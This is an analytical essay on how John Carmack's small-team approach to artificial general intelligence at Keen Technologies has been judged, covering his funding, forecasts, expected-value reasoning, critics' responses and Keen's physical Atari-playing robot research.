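# How John Carmack's Independent, Small-Team Approach to AGI Has Been Judged

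## What Carmack set out to do and why he thought it a good bet

John Carmack is an American programmer who in August 2022 raised $20 million for Keen Technologies (Keen), his company for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can learn and do any intellectual task a human can. Carmack had earlier co-founded the games company id Software in 1991 and was lead programmer of Doom and Quake, which helped define the first-person shooter. From 2000 to 2013 he ran Armadillo Aerospace, a small rocket company near Dallas. He then became chief technology officer of Oculus VR, a maker of virtual-reality headsets that Facebook (now Meta) bought for $2 billion in 2014. In early 2023 he told the business magazine Dallas Innovates, in its *Exclusive Q&A*, that AGI was the "fourth major phase" of his career.

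When Keen raised its money, the best-funded laboratories were making much of their progress by scaling, which means improving AI with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rather than new methods. Their best-known products were large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer and act. Carmack admired this work and expected it to change whole industries, but he doubted that it included everything needed for AGI. He thought perhaps half a dozen insights were still missing.

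### From Oculus to Keen

Carmack had read some classic AI books as a teenager, but games, rockets and virtual reality then kept him too busy to follow the field. Around 2018 he took a computer and a stack of reference works on one of his week-long solitary retreats and rebuilt the basics himself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then invited him to a conference, where Carmack found that Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wanted to recruit him. He was flattered, since he was no expert in machine learning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, a five-hour interview from the summer of 2022, he said he thought OpenAI had wanted him mainly to make its systems run faster.

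He did not join, but he asked Sutskever for a reading list and got about 40 research papers. Sutskever told him that anyone who really learned them would know 90% of what mattered in the field (80%, in the version Carmack gave Fridman). Carmack read them all several times and started running his own experiments.

In November 2019 Carmack gave up his full-time post at Oculus for a consulting role and announced that he would work on AGI. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, Carmack wondered how he would fare with "a problem where the solution really isn't in sight" and said he wanted to find out before he got too old. He had also considered working on cheap nuclear fission. He told Lex Fridman that fission would have involved politics and sizeable teams, neither of which he enjoys, while AGI seemed to be possibly the best chance in history for one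 person to have a very large effect.

For the next two years he funded his own research as what he called a "Victorian gentleman scientist". By his own account, this went only moderately well. He could spend a million dollars a year for the rest of his life without noticing, so nothing stopped him from pursuing side interests. He also caught himself not renting graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks), although the cost was trivial to him. He therefore bought a quarter-million-dollar machine and put it where he would feel bad whenever its fans were silent.

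Carmack also took investors' money to keep himself focused. In a tweet quoted in 80 Level's *John Carmack's AGI Startup Keen Technologies Raises $20 Million*, he called the August 2022 round "explicitly a focusing effort for me". He said he could have funded the company himself, but that other people's money would make him more disciplined. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, led the round with Daniel Gross, co-founder of the start-up Cue. According to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022), the other backers included Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify, and the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) also lists Jim Keller.

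Carmack planned to keep giving Meta about a fifth of his time, but in December 2022 he resigned and declared himself "all in" on Keen. In *John Carmack's New Holy Grail*, a 2023 Dallas Innovates profile, he recalled running Armadillo alongside his software work and said Elon Musk's example had led him to conclude that he had never committed himself enough to Armadillo.

So the $20 million is weak evidence of what the research needed, or that anyone had checked the technical plan. Bryan Chambers, the president of Capital Factory, told the magazine that his firm makes "total moonshot" bets on founders like Carmack because such opportunities are rare. That is a reasonable judgement for a venture firm to make about Carmack's record, but it doesn't show whether he is right about AGI.

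### A company with nothing to sell

Carmack described Keen's commercial plan as "zero near-term business opportunities". He worried about what he called off-ramps, the billion-dollar products a laboratory could stop to build on the way to AGI, each of which would take people away from the distant goal. He had just turned down a proposal from Brendan Iribe, his former partner at Oculus, to start a company together that would generate game content with AI. Carmack thought the company was almost certain to reach a billion-dollar valuation.

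He expected the work to take about a decade and wanted the money to last, which comes to some $2 million a year. In early 2023 the staff besides Carmack consisted of one engineer, Gloria Kennickell, and his brother Peter as finance chief, with one or two more hires likely that year. Carmack worked from an upstairs office at home. (Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, joined as a partner that September and left in July 2026 to start his own laboratory, as Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reported.)

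Other start-ups were raising $100 million or $200 million to fill warehouses with GPUs. Carmack wanted to find the missing insights first and spend several years on small systems that pointed in the right direction. Only then would he "throw some scale at it" to see whether something like a mind emerged.

This limits the losses from failure, but it is in tension with Carmack's belief that some good ideas from the 1970s, 80s and 90s went nowhere because their inventors had only tiny computers to try them on. If he is right, a laboratory that screens its ideas on modest hardware risks rejecting good ones, because small experiments can make them look bad.

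### Two different probabilities

Carmack has given several forecasts, and they are easy to mix up.

| When he said it | What would happen | His odds |
|---|---|---|
| About 2019–2020 | Someone has "signs of life" of AGI in 2030 | 50% |
| Summer 2022 | The same | 55–60% |
| Early 2023 | The same | 60% |
| Early 2023 | The same, by 2050 | 95% |
| Early 2023 | Carmack himself succeeds | "a couple percent" |

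By "signs of life" he means a system that most people would recognise as a general, learning mind, even at a toddler's level. It need not be able to multiply, but a person could interact with it and teach it things. Once such a system exists, he argues, many engineers and developmental psychologists can take over and, unlike schoolteachers, can return their pupil to an earlier state and try two curricula side by side. He said the milestone need not have much economic effect at first. In the same interview, however, he also spoke of a conscious being roughly on a level with humans, which is much more than a toddler.

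That looseness will make the forecast hard to score. "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI," according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The review responded to two statements from September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Brockman, who had once helped pitch OpenAI to Carmack, said that personally he felt "we're there". Neither defined the term. Carmack told Fridman that he misses in current systems a being that keeps learning throughout its life, so his own criterion would not depend on test scores.

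Press reports blurred the numbers further. Dallas Innovates and 80 Level both wrote in 2022 that Carmack thought AGI was less than a decade "from entering the market", although the digital toddler he predicted would not be a product. Dallas Innovates' 2023 profile gave "the effort" a 60% chance of initial success by 2030, which a reader could easily take for Keen's chances. The estimate covered everyone working on AGI, since Carmack told Fridman that signs of life would appear "somewhere".

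He was far more modest about his own prospects. He told investors that he was unlikely to make the breakthrough, but had a "non-negligible chance" of working out some of the important pieces. He said it would be "incredibly hubristic" to claim that he would beat OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. He also allowed for a middling result, in which he would find two clever ideas and then join forces with someone else or sell the company.

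### The expected-value sum

Carmack's bet will probably lose, but he argued that a couple of percent of something worth trillions is "not a bad bet". He was reasoning by expected value, which is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, minus the stake.

Expected gain = (chance of success × value of success) − cost

A 2% chance at $1 trillion, the low end of "trillions", is worth $20 billion on average, a thousand times the $20 million that Keen raised. Since $20 million is 0.002% of $1 trillion, the bet breaks even at one chance in 50,000. Carmack could have overestimated his odds by a factor of a thousand and still not lose on average.

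This reasoning is about the average outcome, but Carmack gets only one try, and a 2% chance of success means a 98% chance of failure. He said that this is a bad way for most people to think, and that he can take the risk because losing would not ruin him. Investors protect themselves differently, by holding many such bets. With fifty independent bets at 2% each, the chance that at least one pays off is about 64%.

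The 2% is the weakest number. Carmack argued that it is above zero because he knows of nobody working on the problem whom he considers much smarter than himself, and because he comes from systems engineering while the rest of the field shares an academic background. Those reasons don't produce a figure, and there is no record of lone programmers attempting AGI from which to work out a success rate. Nobody can tell 2% from 0.02% by intuition. It is also unclear whether the 2% is the chance of working out "some of the important things" or of building AGI first. The first is much likelier, but the trillions would come only from the second.

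The calculation also assumes that whoever discovers AGI would capture its full value, and Carmack's own views give reason to doubt this. He expects the essential program to be short enough to fit on a thumb drive, where anyone could steal it, though a thief would still need a data centre and a way to educate the system. He has also said that the big laboratories can reproduce one another's work within a month or two. If AGI is "essentially inevitable", as he believes, his success would bring it some years sooner, and Keen would earn whatever it could charge for the head start. If Keen captured 1% of a trillion dollars and the true chance of success were 0.2%, neither of them an outlandish assumption, the thousandfold margin would disappear and the expected return would be $20 million, exactly the stake.

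The cost estimate is also too low. Twenty million dollars leaves out ten years of Carmack's work and whatever else he might have done with that time. If the games company he declined would have been worth $1 billion, the break-even chance rises from 0.002% to about 0.1%. A 2% chance is still about twenty times higher. The calculation also omits harm to people who never agreed to the bet, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks AGI is dangerous.

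Even so, the bet can look sensible for a rich man with few other uses for the money. But the thousandfold margin comes almost entirely from the size of the prize, so it would be about the same for any clever person with a plan.

### "A Pascal's Mugging sort of logic"

Carmack partly acknowledged this in his 2019 announcement. He wrote that AGI was possible and enormously valuable and that he had a non-negligible chance of making a difference, "so by a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic, I should be working on it".

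The term "Pascal's mugging" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who pointed out in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging* that a promised payoff can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. The philosopher Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet. Most readers conclude that something has gone wrong but disagree about what.

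In the 2019 thread *John Carmack working on AGI* on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk, one commenter objected to Carmack's term for his reasoning. The commenter found it "kinda sad" because the term describes something a person should never do, but did not object to the work itself. The commenter argued that AI was very likely to be a big deal, that good researchers have a large effect on how a field turns out, and that the problem, though hard, was nothing like guessing a random hundred-character password. Those are ordinary reasons for choosing a job, and they don't depend on an astronomical payoff. Another participant defended Carmack's wording, saying he probably wanted a general name for situations like this and that "Pascal's wager" was unsuitable because the original wager was not a valid argument. Someone conceded in a further comment that no good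 term existed.

The objector was right that Carmack's bet is not a Pascal's mugging. Two percent is some 200 trillion times Pascal's odds in the dialogue, and insurers routinely deal with chances like the break-even one of one in 50,000. No one is raising the prize to overcome Carmack's doubts either, as the mugger does to overcome Pascal's. But the two cases are alike in that whether to take the bet depends very little on the probability, which makes it tempting not to examine the probability at all.

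Carmack openly said of the $20 million, "It might pan out, it probably won't," which is an accurate description of a 2% chance. The commenter's defence of the work depends on whether Carmack, with a handful of colleagues and no background in AI research, could be one of the good researchers who change how the field turns out.

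## Whether a small team can find the missing ideas

A small team can make a difference to AGI only if the missing ideas are small enough for a few people to find. Carmack thinks they are, mainly because the breakthroughs of the 2010s turned out to be simple.

### Half a dozen simple insights

Carmack told Dallas Innovates that the astonishing results of that decade came from "a handful of relatively simple ideas", most of which made perfect sense once he had studied them. He expects the missing ideas to be similar. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he bet that fewer than six key insights remain, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He thinks most of them have already been published. He expects someone to combine a forgotten machine-learning paper with a result from animal training and another from neuroscience, work out a curriculum, and find that this was roughly what AGI required.

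Carmack has some idea of what is missing. He told Fridman that the systems of 2022 lacked long-term memory and lifelong learning. Nobody had worked out how to combine reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by rewards) with the other ways in which networks learn. One of the half-dozen missing ideas may also be a master reward, whatever makes a creature curious and lets it set its own goals without external rewards.

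These are problems, though, and nobody can know how many ideas it will take to solve them until they are solved. Carmack told Fridman that there are "unknown unknowns in the way", which is hard to reconcile with a count of six. Ideas also look simpler once someone has shown that they work. Many equally simple ideas have failed, and Carmack says most of his own do.

Suppose Carmack is right about the number of missing insights, that they are independent of one another, and that Keen has an even chance of finding each, which is generous. Keen would then have a 98% chance of finding at least one and a less than 2% chance of finding all six. If there were twelve, the chance of finding them all would drop to one in 4,096. The premise therefore gives good support to Carmack's modest aim of working out some important pieces, but very little to the hope of building AGI alone.

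The essay *There are no new ideas in AI only new datasets*, which readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News debated in 2025, instead credits progress to new data. If that is right, a small company searching for new ideas is looking for the wrong thing, and large companies are much better placed to collect data. Carmack argued at a fireside chat about his start-up that, with the right algorithm, nobody needs the whole internet. He pointed out that a one-year-old is plainly intelligent, and that a year of life at 30 frames a second is about a billion frames, which he said would fit on a thumb drive. (A one-terabyte drive would allow a kilobyte per frame, enough for small, heavily compressed video.) But a baby also starts with whatever evolution built into its brain.

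### Forty megabytes of brain

Carmack argues that the program for AGI will be "a few tens of thousands of lines of code", which one person could write. By his count, the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines, more than anyone could type in a lifetime, while the core code of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) or AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins) runs to thousands. He cites human DNA as an existence proof that a short program can produce intelligence. He estimates that a person's entire DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information and that the brain's share is about 40 megabytes, "and it's not tightly coded".

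The gigabyte is right. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, which makes some 775 megabytes. Carmack didn't explain where the 40 megabytes came from, but even if we accept the figure, it doesn't give his answer. At 40 bytes for an average line of code:

40,000,000 bytes ÷ 40 bytes per line = 1,000,000 lines

Someone who wrote a hundred lines every day would need 27 years for that. A program of 30,000 lines takes up only 1.2 megabytes, or 3% of the brain's share. To get from the genome to his figure, Carmack has to assume that the other 97% is unnecessary. It might be repetition, instructions for growing and feeding cells, or instincts that a computer can do without. The claim that one person could write the program depends on this assumption. It is plausible, and his remark about loose coding suggests it, but nobody has measured how much is unnecessary.

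A common objection only slightly weakens Carmack's argument from the genome. Critics say that nobody could reconstruct an adult's brain from DNA alone, because DNA needs a living cell to read it and the brain then needs years of experience. But Carmack expects to educate his system after building it, and his estimate of the lines of code needed leaves out the standard software underneath, much as the genome figure leaves out the cell.

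The bigger problem is that a short program can be very hard to find. The LessWrong thread *John Carmack working on AGI* gives the example of a random hundred-character password, which would fit on the back of Carmack's envelope but nobody could guess. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's 40 megabytes, although human researchers search less blindly and can read one another's results.

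The record of small teams is mixed. Three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and trained it on two GPUs. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had 31 authors, even though the model's core code was short.

The claim did win some support. In a mailing list post titled *The code for AGI will be simple*, John Clark (2022) recommended the Fridman interview and picked out this passage as especially relevant to the future of the human race. He quoted Carmack's reasoning with approval but did not test it.

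### One starting point among many

Carmack works outside the large laboratories because of what he calls groupthink. In 2022 OpenAI released an image generator, followed by Google and then Facebook. He attributed this to hiring from a single pool of academics who have similar backgrounds and are "all kind of swimming in the same direction". According to Amii, Sutton's institute in Alberta, Carmack complained when Sutton joined him in 2023 that AI had abundant capital and computing power but was dominated by fashions that might delay breakthroughs.

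The rapid copying can also be taken as good news, because it shows that researchers at these companies will adopt an idea within months once someone has demonstrated that it works. They would presumably do the same with one of Carmack's.

Carmack explains his own role with an analogy from machine learning. Developers train a neural network by giving its parameters random starting values, then repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction reduces the network's errors. This procedure, called gradient descent, finds the best solution near where it started, but there may be a better one elsewhere. One remedy is to start several runs from different points and keep the best result. Carmack describes himself as "one of these random test points". He thinks the industry is heading somewhere fabulous, but nobody knows whether its current direction leads to AGI.

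This is a good argument for having people search elsewhere, but it gives little reason to expect any one of them to succeed, because a developer who starts twelve runs expects to discard eleven. Carmack told Fridman he was surprised that there weren't a dozen rich technical people doing what he does. Having that many would improve the field's chances without improving Carmack's own.

Carmack's investor Bryan Chambers made both arguments in Dallas Innovates' profile. He said that any progress "will add to other people's attempts", and that if Keen achieved AGI, Capital Factory would own part of an enormously valuable company. These benefits conflict, because other people can build on Keen's ideas only if Keen shares them, and sharing them leaves Keen with less to sell.

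Carmack may also not be a very random starting point. He told Fridman that people who learn a subject by the same path end up thinking alike, but his own path began with a reading list from OpenAI's chief scientist. He expects the tools of deep learning to lead "almost certainly" to AGI. One Hacker News commenter on the 2023 interview had hoped for something weirder, perhaps without neural networks. Another warned that people who avoid deep learning often reinvent it poorly. Carmack's position is a sensible compromise between the two, but it is still close to the mainstream approach.

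François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras and then a researcher at Google, made a similar complaint about the field on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said it had ended open publishing at the leading laboratories and set off hype that drew money and people away from everything else: "LLMs have sucked the oxygen out of the room." Around 2015, he said, a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

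Chollet didn't mention Carmack, and someone can think the field is far too narrow yet expect nothing from a particular outsider, so his comments aren't a verdict on Keen. He also had an interest in the matter, since he was there to launch a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes for new ideas. His estimate can't be checked, because nobody can rerun those years without OpenAI. He did act on his view. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post introducing his August 2024 keynote on the subject, he later left Google to found an AI start-up.

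### Ideas before computing power

Chollet's contest offers some evidence on whether Carmack is right to look for ideas before buying large amounts of computing power. It used ARC, visual puzzles that Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. By June 2024 a contestant named Jack Cole had reached 35% with a model about a thousandth the size of the leading ones. He trained the model a little further on each puzzle's examples before it answered. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models that year, scored 5%. The test conditions differed, but a good idea evidently made up for a huge difference in size.

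The advantage didn't last. Mike Knoop, who ran the contest with Chollet, had set a target of 85% and expected it to take years. That December OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, and Chollet, in a statement that Willison reproduces, called it "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". The model could not have entered the contest, which allowed each entry about 12 hours on one modest GPU. But OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, rather than just building a bigger model. So a large laboratory had found an important new idea of its own and had the computing power to exploit it. Even so, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) was still presenting Chollet's remark about the lost years to TechRadar readers in October 2026.

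Some ideas can't be tested cheaply. In January 2022 researchers at Google reported that language models solved many more maths problems when prompted to write out their reasoning step by step. This worked only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than without it, so anyone who had tried the method on a small model would have dropped it. Knoop told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Google paper shocked him, and he gave up running half of the software company Zapier to do AI research.

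Carmack's working habits make that mistake more likely. He has trained himself to treat research as a game of "How quickly can I bust my own idea", an excellent discipline if the test is fair.

Carmack expects AGI to need a lot of hardware. The brain has up to 100 trillion connections, which he puts at some 500 times the number of parameters in GPT-3, although he thinks a computer could manage with far fewer because brains are slow and sloppy. He still expects a human-level system to need thousands of GPUs and to cost perhaps $1,000 an hour at first, with a thousandfold improvement over the next couple of decades. At the initial price, raising one digital toddler for two years in real time would cost $17.5 million, nearly everything Keen raised, for a single attempt, though a toddler might well be cheaper to run than an adult. Even so, $20 million is a budget for finding the ideas, and Carmack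 would probably need much more to test whether they are enough to produce a mind.

### Praise for the engineer, little from the experts

Few AI researchers commented publicly, under their own names, on whether this plan was realistic. Most reactions between 2019 and 2023 came from technology journalists and anonymous forum users, and the favourable ones relied on Carmack's past work. Medley (2019), in *John Carmack steps down as CTO of Oculus*, cited Doom and the Oculus Rift headset and concluded that Carmack "might just be the man that makes fiction a reality". Mollman (2022), in *John Carmack leaves Meta as investors doubt metaverse push by Mark Zuckerberg*, wrote in Fortune that some would call the goal unattainable, but that Carmack would at least face less bureaucracy. The Decoder's *John Carmack's general artificial intelligence startup gets $20 million* (2022) reported his forecasts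 without any outside researcher's assessment of them.

Carmack himself gave the best reason to discount his record. In games, rockets and virtual reality, he told Dallas Innovates, he had "a clear line of sight" to something that didn't exist yet. Nobody has that for AGI, and he said it was "not a simple matter of engineering". His most famous skill, getting exceptional speed out of hardware, has also mattered less than he expected. He told Fridman that he had imagined doing a lot of low-level optimisation, but that 90% of his work was starting four copies of an experiment with different settings. His speed at testing and discarding ideas is probably more useful to him now.

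Sceptics said less about Carmack's late start than might be expected. Carmack raised it himself, admitting to "huge blind spots" that academics could easily point out. A Hacker News commenter, discussing Sutskever's reading list, guessed that the last 10% of what mattered would need 400 papers. Fridman, who has done AI research himself, saw Carmack's unusual background as an advantage. He said that big solutions can come from people like Carmack because nearly everyone else in the field had followed one trajectory. But Fridman is a long-standing fan and was speaking to Carmack as his guest. OpenAI's attempt to recruit Carmack is better evidence that experts thought highly of him, at least as an engineer.

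The press was less enthusiastic about his funding and his goal. TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized* (2023) called the $20 million "relatively modest" and described "signs of life" as a sweeping definition. Futurism joked that all he had left to figure out was "a little thing called 'consciousness'". The joke is a fair comment on how much remains to be worked out, but neither article examined his reasons for thinking a few people could do it.

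One LessWrong commenter took the technical side more seriously. Carmack had told Fridman that the brain is a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, and works differently from the transformer, the design behind LLMs. The commenter concluded that Carmack was betting on a more brain-like architecture. If, within five years, he produced a child-level AGI raised in virtual reality, the commenter wrote, safety researchers should throw out most of their work and study how to make such systems safe. The commenter didn't estimate how likely this was, and the five years end in 2027.

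## What Keen has shown and how it was received

In September 2023 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, became Carmack's research partner. This was a much stronger endorsement of Keen than anything in the early press coverage. Sutton later shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), the two men were working towards "a genuine AI prototype by 2030" that would include signs of life. Carmack had earlier made this forecast for the whole field, and it was now his company's target.

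In a press release, Sutton called Carmack "one of the world's greatest system engineers" and said they agreed on what it takes to create an artificial mind. He also joined Keen, which no other AI researcher of his standing had done, though he kept his professorship and his post at Amii. Joining was a stronger endorsement than the praise, and it shows that he thought Carmack a good partner for his research programme. It is weaker evidence for Carmack's own arguments, because Sutton had already believed for decades that intelligence comes from learning by experience.

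It also made Keen's starting point less random than Carmack had hoped. Carmack said Sutton's work had been "formative" to his AI education, and Khurram Javed, who also worked at Keen, was Sutton's former student. Keen was still outside the mainstream, but it now had much in common with an established school of research in Alberta.

### A game that doesn't wait

Carmack presented Keen's work in May 2025 at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton. By then Keen had six researchers, and they had built a robot that played old Atari games by watching a screen and moving a joystick. According to Amii's page for the recorded talk, *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), his main complaint was that AI research has grown too comfortable in turn-based simulations.

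Programs that learn Atari games usually play in a simulator that pauses after every move until the program chooses the next one, however long that takes. "Reality is not a turn based game", Carmack wrote in *Research Directions*, Keen Technologies' slides for the talk. His robot has to play a game that keeps running while the robot chooses its move.

At first the robot had to read the score from the picture, which Carmack called "surprisingly, the trickiest part". Keen then replaced the console with a small computer that runs the same games and displays the score in a form that a camera can easily read. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, describe the finished system, which works in a loop:

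1. The small computer draws the game 60 times a second on a five-inch screen. A webcam films it at 30 frames a second, and software uses square markers in the corners to find the picture, straighten it and shrink it to 128 by 128 pixels.
2. A neural network looks at a blend of recent pictures and a summary of its own recent moves. It estimates how much reward each of 18 joystick actions would bring and picks the best, except that one time in 64 it picks at random in order to explore. It chooses 15 times a second.
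3. Three small motors move the stick and the fire button of an ordinary Atari controller.
4. A marker beside the picture shows whether the player has just gained a reward, lost one, or neither. A second marker changes at every reward, so that the camera can tell two quick ones from a single one.
5. The network learns between moves. Every fourth frame it adjusts itself using 16 remembered moments, four of them the most recent and the other 12 drawn at random from a store of earlier play.

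A change on the screen takes about 165 milliseconds to produce a movement of the joystick, not counting the time the network takes to choose a move. People react about as fast. But the game advances ten frames during the delay, so the robot must act on where the ball will be. The delay also makes it harder to work out which move earned a point. Carmack reported that the best simulator-trained agents played poorly once he added a delay.

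The joystick can also cause errors. When it moves from one direction to another, it can pass through a third, which the game registers as a move the network never selected. Training on a physical robot is also slow, because nobody can speed it up or run a thousand copies of it on one computer. Programs in simulators often train on hundreds of millions of frames. At 60 frames a second, the robot would need 39 days without a break to get through 200 million.

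### What the robot learned

Javed and colleagues had the robot learn six games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo), with at least four runs of five and a half hours for each game. It improved at all six, by similar amounts from one run to the next. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to step in.

That reliability took some work. The plastic gears in the first motors wore out, and so did the joystick, which the robot moved more roughly than a person does. Keen fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that briefly cuts a motor's power when the motor strains. The robots then ran for weeks. Javed and colleagues say anyone can build the platform for under $1,000, and they have released the code.

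The result is modest evidence about AGI. The first experiment tested whether *existing* learning methods would work on the platform, and they did. The team reported the average reward per step, counting every reward as plus or minus one, so the figures can't be compared directly with human scores. Carmack's statement in his talk that human-level play "looks feasible" is a forecast.

In the second experiment, the team let agents learn for six hours, then tested them on the same robot and on another built to the same design. They played worse on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two games, the team let the agent keep learning on the second robot, and its play improved.

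This is small but real evidence for continual learning, or learning that continues while a system is in use. Two robots that look the same to their makers were different enough to spoil a skill, and further practice helped. The result isn't yet evidence against other methods, because a developer might get the same benefit by training in a simulator that randomly varies the timing and the joystick. Javed and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. The agent also only had to adapt to a slightly different joystick in a game it already knew, which is much less than learning something new without forgetting the old.

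The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026. Its reviewers were judging a research platform, and the paper contains none of the half-dozen insights Carmack says are still missing, so their approval is weak evidence that his route to AGI will work.

### The problems Carmack left open

In Edmonton, Carmack listed his missteps, including working at too low a level and having "avoided larger experiments too long". The second is notable because he had planned to find the ideas on small systems first and add scale later.

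He also listed what his agents couldn't do. One was learning games in sequence, because a network that moves on to a second game tends to overwrite what it learned from the first. Carmack ruled out the usual help of telling the network which game it is playing. Another was using what they had learned from earlier games in a new one. Someone who has played games for years doesn't start a new one "like an idiot", as he put it, but a network often does. He cited Gato, a DeepMind system trained on many tasks at once, for which learning a new game from scratch worked better than building on what it already knew.

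Rewards are a third difficulty. Atari games hand out points constantly, while most human tasks pay off only at the end. The arithmetic inside Keen's own agent shows why this matters. The network learns to predict the following sum:

target = r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + 0.99² r₃ + … + 0.99¹¹ r₁₂ + 0.99¹² V

Here r₁ to r₁₂ are the rewards in the next 12 frames, and V is the network's estimate of all later rewards. Each frame of delay takes 1% off a reward's value. At 30 frames a second, a reward one second away keeps 74% of its value and a reward ten seconds away keeps only 5%. This discount rate is fine for Pong but would be unworkable for a task that takes an afternoon.

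Carmack proposed a benchmark for the first two problems. An agent would play perhaps eight games in turn, for 400,000 frames each, and go through the set three times. The total would be 9.6 million frames, or 44 hours of play at normal speed. Only the last round would count toward the score. An agent that forgot each game as it learned the next would do badly. The details were tentative (most have question marks on Keen Technologies' slides), but such a test would be far easier to score than "signs of life".

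### Why not language models?

Carmack's shortest answer, from the same slides, is that "LLMs can know everything without learning anything". Developers train an LLM on shuffled text from many sources, so the order doesn't matter, whereas an animal learns from one continuous stream and its actions affect what it meets next. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *John Carmack talk at Upper Bound 2025* quoted notes in which Carmack said he believed in "learning from a stream of interactive experience, as humans and animals do". He added that training on shuffled text, which he called the blender approach, could still change the world, but that plenty of people were already working on it.

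Carmack isn't hostile to LLMs. In a 2025 statement that Willison reproduces, he said AI tools would let small teams accomplish more. He chose his approach partly based on where one more researcher would be useful, and that reason holds even if LLMs turn out to be enough for AGI.

The technical part of Carmack's objection is weaker than it was in 2022, because the large laboratories have since added reinforcement learning to LLM training. His remaining objection is that this training normally stops before anyone uses the model.

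The best argument in the Hacker News thread was about whether that matters. A commenter named sigmoid10, who claimed to be an AI researcher, thought a model could simply keep notes and look them up when needed, as a processor uses memory. Another commenter compared this to "keeping a journal because your memory is failing". Notes work well for facts, such as what kind of cake someone wants for a birthday, but they look like a poor substitute for practice in the case of Keen's second robot, whose error was in fine timing.

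### "Isn't that what DeepMind did 12 years ago?"

One participant in the thread asked almost exactly that question, and many others had the same thought. In 2013, DeepMind had taught a program to play Atari games from the picture alone. Sigmoid10 pointed out that programs had passed human scores on most of the games years before without producing a useful general method, and called Atari "a fun academic exercise, but nothing more". The commenter also held that learning in the real world was impossible because current algorithms need too much practice. Keen's robot is a counterexample, although the games it learned in an afternoon were simple.

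The commenter gregdeon, who had watched the talk live, answered that Atari only *looks* solved. The commenter said that an hour of playing one game shouldn't erase what a system has learned about another, and that real motors wear out and produce phantom inputs. Someone replied that a programmer could add delay and random noise to a simulator. That would reproduce much of the hardware's behavior, but the programmer has to know what to add, and nobody at Keen had deliberately introduced the difference between the two robots.

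The harshest critic, abc-1, predicted that Carmack would take an existing algorithm, make it run in real time on real hardware, and find that the field had moved on. Everyone would say "neat" and move on, abc-1 wrote, and the work would be "completely useless". The prediction was to be checked in one to two years, and thirteen months later Keen published a paper that fits the first half rather well. But "completely useless" goes too far, because other researchers can build the platform, and the body-swap experiment found something that would have been hidden in a simulator.

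Another commenter asked why Carmack insisted on real time. Some abilities may require more computation than a machine can do in a fifteenth of a second, so the rule could exclude the methods he is looking for. This objection is stronger than the one about old games. Carmack's slides suggest a partial answer, having the robot use a large remote GPU, but he has no way of knowing how much computing power would be enough.

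Plenty of people approved. Several in the thread were glad that someone with Carmack's resources was working on learning from experience, and one said that the experts might far outpace him, or he might find something none of them had cared to look into. In *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, a post on the blog Notes by Lex, a self-described big fan liked the idea of a talented person looking beyond LLMs but couldn't see why an LLM trained on enough recordings of robots playing games wouldn't do just as well. According to the post, Carmack had acknowledged this point himself by referring to "The Bitter Lesson". That 2019 essay by Sutton is awkward for a company with little computing power, because it argues that general methods with more computing power keep beating clever designs.

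Nearly all these people were anonymous or commented on the slides before the recording came out. The most informed verdict on Keen came from inside the company a year later.

### Sutton and Javed leave

On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving to found Oak Lab. Constantin reported that Sutton praised Carmack and Keen, and said that he and Javed had "broken away" to take "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Cole, 2026) quotes more of the statement. In it, Sutton wrote that Oak Lab, like Keen, believes in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience, but considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas rather than more tweaks.

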